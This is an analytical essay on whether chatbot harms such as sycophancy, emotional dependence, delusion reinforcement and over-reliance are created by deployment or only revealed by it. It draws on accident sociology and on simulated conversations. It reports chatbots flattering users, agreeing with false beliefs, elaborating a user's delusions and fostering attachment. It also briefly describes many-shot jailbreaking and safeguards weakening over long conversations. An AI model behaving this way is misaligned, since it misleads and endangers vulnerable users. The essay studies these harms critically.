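# Which chatbot failures does deployment create, and which does it only reveal?

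## What it means for deployment to create a failure

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are programs that hold open-ended conversations with people. They run on large language models, which produce text from patterns in a very large body of writing. Clinicians, researchers and plaintiffs in lawsuits have linked these products to several kinds of psychological harm. Some of these harms were probably already present in the model or the person, and use only revealed them. Others may arise only when a person and a chatbot interact at length. The difference matters because a developer can find a defect in the model in the laboratory, but a harm that arises from the interaction may never appear there.

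### How developers train a chatbot

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and the model adjusts its internal settings until it predicts the next word well. The resulting base model has broad information but is poorly suited to being an assistant. In post-training, the developer refines it by giving it good answers to imitate, then applying reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the ratings are based on people's choices. A rater typically compares two replies to the same prompt and picks one. The developer trains a separate reward model on many such choices to predict what raters prefer, then uses those predictions to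 train the chatbot's model.

This process can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Agreement alone does not qualify, since a chatbot that confirms a correct sum is doing its job. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the route from ratings to sycophancy mathematically. In their idealized account, training changes the probability of each reply y as follows:

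p_trained(y) = p_base(y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the score from the reward model, β is the strength of the training pressure, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief that the base model would endorse 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every endorsing reply one point higher than every correcting reply. With these invented numbers, the trained model endorses the belief 54% of the time when β is 1 and 76% of the time when β is 2. If the base model almost never endorses the belief, the same difference in scores changes little.

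Training pressure enlarges such a tilt but does not create it, so the tilt must have another source. Raters are the obvious candidates, though the evidence for this is weaker than people often assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices. The preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and the gap was often widest where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the claim that people reward flattery across the board, but it is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' mechanism, which needs a tilt only on prompts where the user is wrong. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on rival replies, the gap reached 23.4 points for invalid claims about moral or interpersonal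 matters.

Developers also use language models to grade replies, and these automated judges are another possible source. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for desirable values such as empathy and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained with instructions emphasizing 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values. The team picked the values for their likely effect, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't estimate its size in commercial products.

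### What deployment adds

Deployment is the release of a system to real users, with its interface, memory, updates and commercial setting. The model is one part of that system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

Conversations in the product can run long. The model's input for each reply includes the earlier exchange, so everything the user has said can shape the answer. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's rules. Risk can also be spread across separate conversations that are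 each harmless by themselves, a problem OpenAI addressed in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

Many products also keep a memory, often a short profile of the user that the software places before each new question. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 people, then asked five models for personal advice with and without that history. Memory profiles raised excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used synthetic profiles and found an increase in all 14 models they tried, averaging 7 percentage points and ranging from 0.3 to 21.4. A profile that belonged to somebody else made little difference, which suggests that the match with the user matters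 more than the extra text itself.

A chatbot is available at any hour and does not tire. Bengio and colleagues list round-the-clock access among the reasons specialist chatbots can help people with depression, but it also lets a person talk through the night with no other person in the conversation.

Finally, companies retrain their models on what users like. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that it had trained with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the votes and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. When users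 vote for replies that please them and the company retrains the model on those votes, the new model pleases them more. A test of one fixed version of the model does not include this feedback loop.

### Three failures

A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for comfort or companionship, find that reliance hard to give up, and lose other relationships or activities to it. This can happen with companion apps, which companies design for emotional engagement, and with general assistants that people first opened for work.

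Delusion reinforcement occurs when a chatbot's replies strengthen or add to a user's fixed false belief. For example, a chatbot might agree with a man who suspects his neighbors of spying on him, then suggest how they are doing it. "AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms linked to chatbot use.

People over-rely on a system when they accept its output or hand it tasks more than its accuracy or their own interest in learning warrants. A student who submits a chatbot's wrong answer is over-relying on it, and so is one who submits a right answer but learns nothing.

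Research on dependence, cognitive over-reliance and AI psychosis has developed largely separately. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) sorted 119 articles and placed 36 under dependence, 15 under cognitive over-reliance and only 7 under AI psychosis. They noted that the fields had developed partly independent terms and methods.

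### Created, revealed and inherited

Four terms describe where a failure comes from:

- Revealed flaw: a defect already in the model, which adequate testing of the model alone would have shown. If a model gives the wrong dose of a common drug whenever anyone asks, release has merely spread the error.
- Revealed vulnerability: a harm the person would probably have suffered without the chatbot, which the chatbot only made visible or gave its content. Someone already sliding into psychosis may decide that a chatbot is sending coded messages, and might otherwise have decided the same about the radio.
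- Created failure: a harm that would not have occurred, or not to that degree, without sustained interaction between person and chatbot.
- Inherited failure: a kind of failure known from earlier technologies that reappears with chatbots, whatever the cause of a given case.

"Inherited" describes whether a kind of harm is older than chatbots, while the other terms describe whether a chatbot caused a particular person's harm. People often confuse the two questions. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output over contrary evidence, was familiar in aviation long before chatbots. A doctor who accepts a chatbot's mistaken diagnosis makes an old kind of error, but the chatbot still caused this instance of it. The belief that a language model has become conscious and chosen the user as its messenger could hardly have existed before language models, yet the person who holds it may have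 been about to fall ill anyway. Sociological theories of accidents mainly address whether a technology brings its own kinds of failure, while questions of cause belong to epidemiology.

Lawyers further distinguish general causation, whether an exposure can and does cause a harm in a population, from specific causation, whether it did so in one person. *INFERENCE*, a paper on causal analysis in legal medicine, illustrates the step from general to specific causation with lung cancer, which is 25 times as common in lifetime smokers as in nonsmokers. A ratio that large makes it reasonable to attribute an individual smoker's cancer to smoking. For chatbots, even general causation was unsettled in February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem.

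### Three tests

A failure that appears when someone tests the model alone with short prompts is a revealed flaw. If the failure does not appear, deployment may or may not have created it, because short prompts miss a good deal. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for this. Replies that look harmless one by one can add up to a harmful pattern, and some behavior surfaces only after several turns. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) includes an example of the second. A user asked Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood them better than their sister did, and the model at first distinguished its responses from human understanding. When the user pressed the comparison, it called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

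Even so, a scripted user could have pressed the point equally well, and a failure that a long script can bring out without a real person still counts as a revealed flaw. Cases are harder to classify when the harm is not in the text at all and researchers have to measure people to find it. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a tester can classify a reply as empathetic without learning whether it fostered dependence, since dependence is a fact about the user. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) makes a similar point about companion apps, where a single message only partly shows whether someone's use has become compulsive or exclusive.

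Whether deployment created a harm depends partly on whether the person would have come to similar harm by another route. By the standard definition, set out in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005), an exposure has an effect on an individual if the outcome with it differs from the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person at the same time, so researchers usually estimate an average effect by comparing groups. They must also specify the alternative to the chatbot, which might look harmful compared with a patient friend but harmless compared with an online forum full of conspiracy theories. The groups need to be alike in other respects too, and they may well not be, because people with existing vulnerabilities tend to use chatbots more heavily. A higher rate of illness among heavy users could therefore reflect vulnerabilities they had before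 they started.

One way to test whether deployment creates a failure is to change one feature of the product, for example by switching off memory, capping the length of conversations or restoring an older model, and then count harms. This follows the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, quoted in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, for whom the decisive question was whether changing a feature of the environment would alter how often the undesirable event happens. The test can be run on the product's own users, so there is no need to find similar people who have never used a chatbot, and if the harms change, the developer knows what to fix. However, companies seldom change one thing at a time. The April 2025 update, for example, combined new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. Finding no change is also only weak evidence that a feature was harmless, because long conversations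 may do the same damage as memory once memory is switched off.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot for a year, and 30 of them would have had a psychotic episode that year without it. All figures here are invented.

If the expected 30 episodes occur and 28 of the patients mention the chatbot, the chatbot has changed the content of the episodes but not their frequency. A psychiatrist who saw those 28 patients could easily conclude that it had made episodes more frequent. If 40 episodes occur, 10 are in excess, but nobody can tell which 10, since all 40 patients may have talked to the chatbot constantly and had delusions about it. Without further information, the chance that any one patient's episode is among the excess is one in four. With a 25-fold risk like that of smoking, it would be 24 in 25.

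The totals can be equal even when some people are harmed and others benefit. Epidemiologists sort people into four groups: those who would fall ill with or without an exposure, those who would fall ill only with it, those who would fall ill only without it, and those who would stay well either way. The table shows three ways to divide the 100,000 users among these groups, leaving out the last group.

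| | Ill either way | Ill only with the chatbot | Ill only without it | Episodes without the chatbot | Episodes with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content changes, frequency does not | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Frequency rises | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Harm and benefit cancel out | 20 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

In the bottom row, the chatbot made ten people ill and kept ten others well, perhaps by persuading them to see a doctor early, so the totals are the same as in the top row. Because harms and benefits cancel out in the totals, an excess of 10 means that the chatbot harmed at least ten people.

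A yearly count of episodes can also miss harm when a chatbot changes only their timing. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) distinguishes cases that, without the exposure, would not have happened by the end of a study from cases that would still have happened during the study, but later. If a chatbot brings on an episode in March that would otherwise have come in October, it caused the March episode, but the count for the year stays the same. The count also misses severity. If thirty episodes each lasted twice as long because a chatbot kept agreeing with the patient, the total would still be 30, but deployment would have created a failure of degree.

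## What sociologists say about how technologies produce their own accidents

Comparing groups of users can show whether a chatbot makes a harm more common, but someone has to suspect the harm first. Since the 1970s, sociologists have asked why the people who build and run a technology so often fail to foresee its accidents. They have mostly studied reactors, aircraft and spacecraft. Five of their accounts lead to different expectations about chatbots.

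### Every invention brings its own accident

The French theorist Paul Virilio wrote in *The Museum of Accidents* (1986) that whoever invented the ship also invented the shipwreck. The locomotive brought the derailment, the airplane brought the air crash and electricity brought electrocution. On this view, each tool brings a particular danger. A ship is useful because it carries people over deep water, where they can also drown, so nobody can remove the danger entirely without giving up the ship.

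Virilio wanted people to study accidents openly. Engineers use simulators to expose an accident "in order not to be exposed to it", and he thought science museums should do the same by exhibiting breakdowns as well as polished machines. He helped organize such an exhibition in Paris in 2002. In his catalogue text, reprinted as *The Museum of Accidents* (2006), he noted that some carmakers ran more than 400 crash tests a year, but people still died on the roads. He also feared an "integral accident", a chain reaction of failures across the whole planet.

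### Warnings that nobody acts on

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner examined the public inquiries into three disasters to see what the organizations involved had known beforehand. The organizations had held rigid beliefs about where danger lay, concentrated on another problem that acted as a decoy, and neglected complaints from outsiders.

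The article *Barry Turner* describes the sequence Turner proposed for how disasters develop. An organization starts with accepted beliefs about hazards and takes precautions to match. During an "incubation period", events that conflict with those beliefs pile up unnoticed. After the disaster, an inquiry turns a confusing problem into a well-defined one, and its recommendations change what people believe. Turner called such disasters failures of foresight. The sociologist John Downer points out in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) that if a disaster had warning signs, somebody could in principle have prevented it, however difficult in practice.

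### Small faults that combine

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some accidents have no usable warning signs. His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, which he analyzed in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981).

The trouble probably began when a faulty valve let water into equipment that treats the plant's cooling water, which interrupted the flow of cold water that carries heat away from the reactor. A backup supply should have taken over, but workers had closed two of its valves for a routine test and left them closed. According to Downer, a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have revealed this. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room light for this valve showed only the signal the valve had received, which was to close.

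The operators now had contradictory readings. Pressure was falling in the reactor core but rising in the pressurizer, a vessel that keeps the cooling water under pressure, and no instrument measured the water level in the core directly. They had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill up, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were forcing water into the system. The reactor lost still more coolant, and over half of the core melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow counts four failures. Three of them had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four separately.

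Perrow built a general theory of accidents on two properties of systems, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a failure spreads along an expected path. A system is tightly coupled when its processes run quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

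In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow concluded that complex, tightly coupled systems such as nuclear plants will sooner or later have accidents. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, though rare. He argued that precautions can even make things worse, because every safety device adds parts that can interact with the rest. He recommended redesigning the most dangerous of these systems, scaling them back or abandoning them.

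Warnings had been recorded before the Three Mile Island accident, which seems to support Turner. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators also cut back the emergency pumps. That plant was running at about nine percent of capacity, and the operators found the fault before it damaged the core. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor, proposed alerting other plants, but the company still had not done so when the accident happened.

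Perrow replied that the warning stood out only in hindsight. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events each year, and nobody had a good way to sort them. The company sent out new instructions after the accident, but these proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them a few months later, and the industry went back to something close to the old ones.

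### Danger signs that become acceptable

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch because O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets, had failed. All seven astronauts died. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had argued the night before the launch that the seals might fail in the freezing weather.

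NASA had known for years before the Challenger disaster that the shuttle's seals were being damaged. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers looked for the cause after a flight and made a fix, such as adding heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. In a 1996 book, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Reviewers judged damage against what earlier reviews had accepted, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan insists that nobody was playing Russian roulette and calls the process "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

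Turner's organizations had overlooked or misread their warnings, whereas NASA had repeatedly examined this one and judged it acceptable. Those decisions also shifted the burden of proof. Engineers had once needed to show a flight was safe, but by 1986, Barkett and colleagues write, those who wanted to stop a launch had to show it was unsafe.

### Reasonable assumptions that turn out false

On April 28, 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands, lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant died and 65 people were injured. Investigators blamed corrosion and metal fatigue, the weakening of metal under repeated stress. Engineers already knew that the skin of some early 737s tended to crack. Downer asks why they had been confident that cracks could not tear an aircraft open.

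Boeing's engineers expected cracks to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them, and they expected the design to contain any that broke through. They had divided the fuselage skin into panels 10 inches square and bordered each with tear straps, strips that would redirect a crack. A ruptured panel would then flap open and release the cabin pressure in a controlled way. For extra safety, the design allowed for a 40-inch tear across two panels, because the engineers thought the worst rupture would come from a broken engine blade. They tested this by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurized section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as planned.

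Boeing also tested for fatigue. Pressurizing the cabin, usually once per flight, stresses the fuselage, and engineers regarded the number of these cycles as the main cause of fatigue. They put a half-section of fuselage through 150,000 cycles, twice the design goal for the aircraft's life, and no major cracks appeared.

That half-section was new, properly bonded and kept in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, flew in warm, salty air and had faulty bonding between its metal sheets. The glue came on a tape that assembly workers had to keep cold until it was in place. The bond was weaker if the tape was so cold that moisture condensed on it, or so warm that the glue began to set early.

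In the Aloha aircraft, salt water got into the gaps between the sheets. Corrosion forced the sheets further apart and put stress on the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around a row of rivet holes. These suddenly joined into a single crack longer than 40 inches, which the tear straps could not stop. Boeing had also tested an older airframe, but it had sound bonding and had not been flying in Hawaii.

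Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a technical assumption that was reasonable to hold but false. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), he explains why testing cannot rule such accidents out. Testers can control only a limited number of factors, but any number of factors might matter. They use their existing theory to choose which ones to control, so a mistake in the theory can end up in the test. Boeing's engineers thought cycles caused fatigue, so they counted cycles and left out salt.

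In another of Downer's examples, a German company in the 1990s altered a common bacterium to turn plant waste into alcohol. The US Environmental Protection Agency's initial safety tests used sterile soil. When researchers at Oregon State University added the bacterium to soil with its usual microorganisms, the wheat growing there died within two weeks. Scientists still dispute how close the bacterium came to causing a disaster. But the tests in sterile soil left out the organisms that the bacterium would interact with, much as testing a language model alone leaves out the user.

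Downer compares his accidents with Perrow's on five points:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone foresee it? | No, because small faults can combine in too many ways | No, because the false assumption looks sound |
| Where is it more likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
| Will it happen again? | Probably not in the same way | Probably, until someone corrects the assumption |
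| Does it challenge what engineers believe? | Rarely | Yes |
| Can engineers learn much from it? | No | Yes |

Engineers learn nothing new about valves from one that sticks, and the combination of faults at Three Mile Island might never occur again. But if the Aloha aircraft had not failed, another aging 737 probably would have. Metal fatigue brought down a de Havilland Comet airliner in 1954, and investigators could not work out why because the wreck was lost at sea. Another Comet crashed from the same cause within four months. Investigators then recovered wreckage and found that stress had concentrated at the corners of the square windows. Manufacturers have avoided square windows since.

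Real accidents fit these categories less neatly. The events at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island were so alike that Perrow compared one to a simulation of the other. He noted that the plant's designers had not realized steam in the system could produce misleading readings, which sounds like one of Downer's false assumptions. Barkett and colleagues interpret Three Mile Island as normalized deviance, because the operators had grown used to working around minor faults. Downer suggests that *Challenger* may have been an epistemic accident, because a shuttle differed from predictions in many ways and engineers could not know in advance which differences mattered, but Perrow attributed it to large, avoidable mistakes. If one accident can illustrate several theories, a good fit after the event is weak evidence for any of them. Working out each theory's predictions in advance is more informative.

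### What each account predicts for chatbots

If Virilio is right, the harm should come from what people value in the product. Users like a chatbot that is always available, patient, agreeable and competent. But comfort at any hour could turn into dependence, an attentive and agreeable listener could strengthen a delusion, and good answers could lead people to stop checking them. Companies could not remove such harms without also removing something users want, so a harm they could remove without making the product less useful would suggest an ordinary defect.

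Turner's account predicts that a company's files would contain complaints from outsiders or memos from employees, written before the harm became widely known, while the company was concentrating on some other danger. Vaughan's account predicts that the files would also show staff discussing these warnings and classifying them as tolerable, with the standard loosening from one release to the next as long as nothing terrible seemed to happen. Only documents can show whether chatbot makers had such warnings and what they did with them.

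Perrow's account predicts rare accidents, each with its own combination of causes. One might involve a faulty memory profile, a recent update, a missed safety check and a user who had not slept. Fixing that combination would do little to prevent the next accident. But there are far more chatbot users than reactors, so the same combination is more likely to recur. Suppose a million different combinations of faults can cause an accident, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of occurring in a given conversation. With these invented numbers, a billion conversations would produce about 1,000 accidents, probably with no more than one pair sharing a cause. A hundred billion conversations would produce about 100,000 accidents and about 5,000 such pairs. Some repeats would be compatible with Perrow's theory, but a single pattern behind a large share of cases would count against it.

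Downer's account predicts such a pattern, in which many users who have never met suffer the same failure because their products all rest on the same false assumption. One possible assumption is that replies that are harmless individually are also harmless in a long conversation. Once the failure became known, developers would change their design assumptions and their tests, as aircraft engineers did after the Aloha accident.

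None of these patterns would prove that chatbots cause the harm. If thousands of people would have become psychotic anyway and then talked to a chatbot, their cases would look alike too. A company may also change its design because of bad publicity, whether or not it has learned anything. The predictions help distinguish kinds of failure once there is other evidence that deployment created one.

### Is a long conversation complex and tightly coupled?

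Perrow's encyclopedia entry lists the features of complex systems, and a long conversation with a chatbot has several of them. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next, which creates a feedback loop. The model's training, its memory of the user and the product's safety measures can interact. The company has only indirect information about the user's state of mind, and nobody fully understands how the model arrives at a reply. In other respects a conversation is simple, because the messages form a single sequence and anyone with the transcript can read every step.

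The harm also seems to arise differently from the accident at Three Mile Island, where several things broke or were in the wrong position. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which is about systems designed to seem social and caring, traces harm to the effect of a whole sequence of warm, appropriate replies on the user's beliefs and attachments. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) likewise attributes one class of harms to engagement that accumulates over time. Harm that accumulates does not depend on an unlikely coincidence, so a sequence that harms one person could harm another in much the same way, which is closer to Downer's theory than to Perrow's.

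Conversations are also loosely coupled by most of Perrow's criteria. A summary of his book *Normal Accidents* by AHRQ, a US health agency, describes tightly coupled processes as time-dependent, meaning that once started, they must finish within a certain period. A chat has no such deadline. The user can stop, sleep on it or ask a friend, and Perrow associates such delays and substitutes with loose coupling.

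But this slack helps only if the person uses it. Someone who has talked to a chatbot through the night for a week and stopped answering friends has few other sources of correction. Perrow describes systems that became more loosely coupled over the years, such as air traffic control after it adopted separate routes. With chatbots, dependence or a growing delusion might tighten the coupling within weeks, for one user at a time.

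Perrow's theory fits a company's whole service somewhat better than it fits a single conversation. Everyone who uses a model depends on the same component, so a bad update reaches all of them at once. The combination of changes behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 resembles the interacting faults that Perrow described. But OpenAI could begin restoring the earlier version within days, an option that operators of an overheating reactor do not have, so a chatbot belongs nearer to a university than to a nuclear plant on Perrow's chart.

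### Objections and replies

Virilio's thesis is hard to refute. After any failure, an observer can say that the invention had always carried that accident, and no observation could show that an invention carried none. The thesis also doesn't predict how common the accident will be, and Virilio recommends simulation but offers no other method for discovering it in advance. Developers can still use the thesis to decide where to look. They can list what users value in a product, ask what happens to someone who gets a great deal of it for months, and test the answers.

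Downer reports and answers several objections to normal accident theory from Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial safety. Hopkins complained that the theory offers little help with prevention. Downer considers this a strength, since it forces people to accept that they can avoid some accidents only by not building certain systems. Hopkins also thought the theory was seriously limited because it covers so few accidents. Downer agrees that it covers few but sees no problem, because Perrow never claimed that most accidents were normal. Hopkins's objection that people can disagree about whether a given accident is normal is harder to dismiss. Downer answers that the category is an ideal type, useful even when individual cases are ambiguous. This defends the category as a way of thinking but doesn't give investigators a clear rule for classifying real cases.

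Research on high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, also challenges Perrow's theory. These organizations run dangerous operations with very few accidents, which researchers credit to constant training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. In reply, Perrow relies on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who compared the two theories using accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons. Sagan found that training had often been ineffective and that organizations had put their own interests ahead of learning.

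Whoever is right about the military, the high-reliability model transfers poorly to chatbots. It assumes trained operators, but chatbot users are members of the public, who may be unwell. It also takes time. In Downer's view, airliners became safe because manufacturers kept their designs very similar for decades, so the lessons of each crash still applied to the next aircraft. Chatbot companies replace their models far more often, and lessons from one model may not apply to the next.

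Calling an accident unforeseeable may also give companies an excuse. Perrow observed that owners like to describe an accident as unique, because nobody can hold them liable for a freak event. If that fails, they describe it as a single fault that they have since fixed. After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox blamed one valve and the operators. Perrow thought owners would resist the label "normal accident", because using it would mean admitting that their system will fail again.

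Downer's category, the epistemic accident, is more attractive to a defendant because it implies that people acted reasonably. He concedes that companies could invoke it to avoid blame and that he has no simple rule for telling which accidents deserve the label. But his theory limits how long the excuse lasts. He writes that if regulators kept testing bacteria in sterile soil after the Oregon experiment, a disaster that followed would not be an epistemic accident. He also accepts that the label fits the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident less well if the plant's operators should have kept up with newer research on earthquakes. A chatbot company might reasonably say that it could not have foreseen the first cases of some harm. That defense would be much weaker for cases that occurred after it learned of the first ones, or if it had received earlier warnings.

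### How researchers have applied these ideas to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) applied Perrow's theory to AI. They argued that AI systems were already highly complex and would become tightly coupled as different algorithms began to interact directly, so a normal accident would eventually happen. However, a conversation between one person and one chatbot can be harmful without any interaction between algorithms.

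Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's theory to the companies that develop AI. They identify four conditions that allow danger signs to become normal:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Past success gives people false confidence.
- The division of labor keeps information from those who make the decisions.
- Outside oversight loses its independence.

Their clearest example of weakened oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor data. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. AI companies similarly write their own safety policies, run the evaluations and enforce the results. When they release a model and nothing visibly goes wrong, they treat this as evidence that their evaluations work.

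Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". Companies might revise their safety policies because standards are slipping or because they have learned something. To tell these apart, Barkett and colleagues propose comparing the dates of revisions with other events. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety findings, and if standards are slipping, revisions should follow competitors' moves and make the policies more permissive.

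Another weakness is that all three cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organizations drift in this way without one. Perrow made the same complaint about accident investigations, which identify the conditions at the plant that failed but rarely check how many safe plants had the same conditions. Chatbot harms would also be harder to track than O-ring damage. NASA's engineers could examine the O-rings after each flight, but a company will not notice that a user has become dependent unless it measures dependence.

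Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, come closer to Virilio in their account of chatbots that seem human. They argue that the harms of these products are not malfunctions, because the humanlike features that encourage attachment also keep people using the product, which is what the company wants. As attachment grows, ordinary use intensifies and so does the harm, a process they call "harm creep". They also suggest that some safety work makes matters worse, because trying to give a chatbot a kinder, better-behaved personality may make it easier to become attached to, while leaving users responsible for protecting themselves.

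This claim is more specific than Virilio's, and researchers could test it by giving some users a less humanlike version of the same chatbot and checking whether fewer of them become dependent. If dependence stayed the same, humanlike design would be a less likely cause. If dependence fell and users also found the chatbot less helpful or comforting, the result would support the view that the harm comes from the same qualities people value.

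## How delusions grow in mathematical models and simulated conversations

If replies can be harmless individually but harmful together, some process must connect them, and researchers have proposed one for delusions. Some have modeled it mathematically or had language models play the user, while others have given commercial models long scripted conversations. None of this work measures effects on real people, but it can show whether the process is possible and how readily existing models contribute to it.

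### The feedback loop

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call the process bidirectional belief amplification, because the user and the chatbot each push the other further. In their example, a user's colleagues have gone to lunch without inviting them. The loop runs as follows:

1. The user states a suspicion, often with some doubt. Here the user thinks the colleagues did it on purpose but wonders whether they are overthinking it.
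2. The model agrees and elaborates, perhaps by suggesting other signs that the colleagues are hostile.
3. The user takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable, sympathetic outsider. The reply also joins the conversation history, which the model receives as input for its next answer.
4. The user's next message starts from a stronger suspicion, and the model answers it with a history that already contains its own agreement.

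The model's side of the loop depends on in-context learning, the way language models adapt their output to patterns in the text they receive. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compares this process with a known attack, in which filling a model's input with examples of forbidden behavior makes the model more likely to produce that behavior. Hundreds of messages about a conspiracy might have a similar effect, even though a user who is becoming deluded isn't trying to defeat the safeguards.

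*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) divides the chatbot's contribution into three parts and calls their combined effect an "amplification spiral". The first is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot copies the user's vocabulary and sentence patterns. The second is hyperpersonalized generation, in which it produces new material from the user's history and ideas, and the third is sycophancy.

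One of their examples shows why they separate sycophancy from adding details to a delusion. A man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. A merely sycophantic chatbot could have agreed that the receipt looked suspicious. ChatGPT reportedly found references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. If this distinction is right, a company could train a model to flatter less, and the model could still add details to a user's delusion.

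Augustin and colleagues have separate evidence for each part of the spiral, but the spiral itself is a hypothesis because nobody has shown that the parts combine to produce delusions. Their framework also doesn't explain why so few users are affected. They warn against taking the phrase "folie à deux" literally. Psychiatrists use it for two people who share a delusion, typically because a dominant partner has passed it to the other, whereas a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on.

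### Two language models in conversation

To test the loop, Dohnány and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play the user and the chatbot. They told the simulated users to show different levels of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. They ran 300 conversations of ten turns each, all starting from the missed lunch. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

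The chatbot and the user influenced each other. A more paranoid chatbot message predicted a more paranoid user message next (regression coefficient 0.374), and a more paranoid user message predicted a more paranoid reply (0.450). The analysis controlled for how paranoid each side had already been and for the general trend over the conversation.

However, the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, reasoning that a real one might drift into that role over a long conversation. They therefore assumed part of what the simulation would need to show. The same model also played both sides and graded them. Since language models adapt to the text they receive, the simulated user may have grown more paranoid for the same reason as the simulated chatbot. A person might instead have become irritated, or asked the colleagues about lunch. Dohnány and colleagues accept that their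 simulation can reveal little about human thinking.

If the loop is real, interrupting one of its steps should weaken it. Consistent with this, *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusion-related language escalated much less when the chatbot's replies took account of a running score of how delusional the user's language had become.

### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

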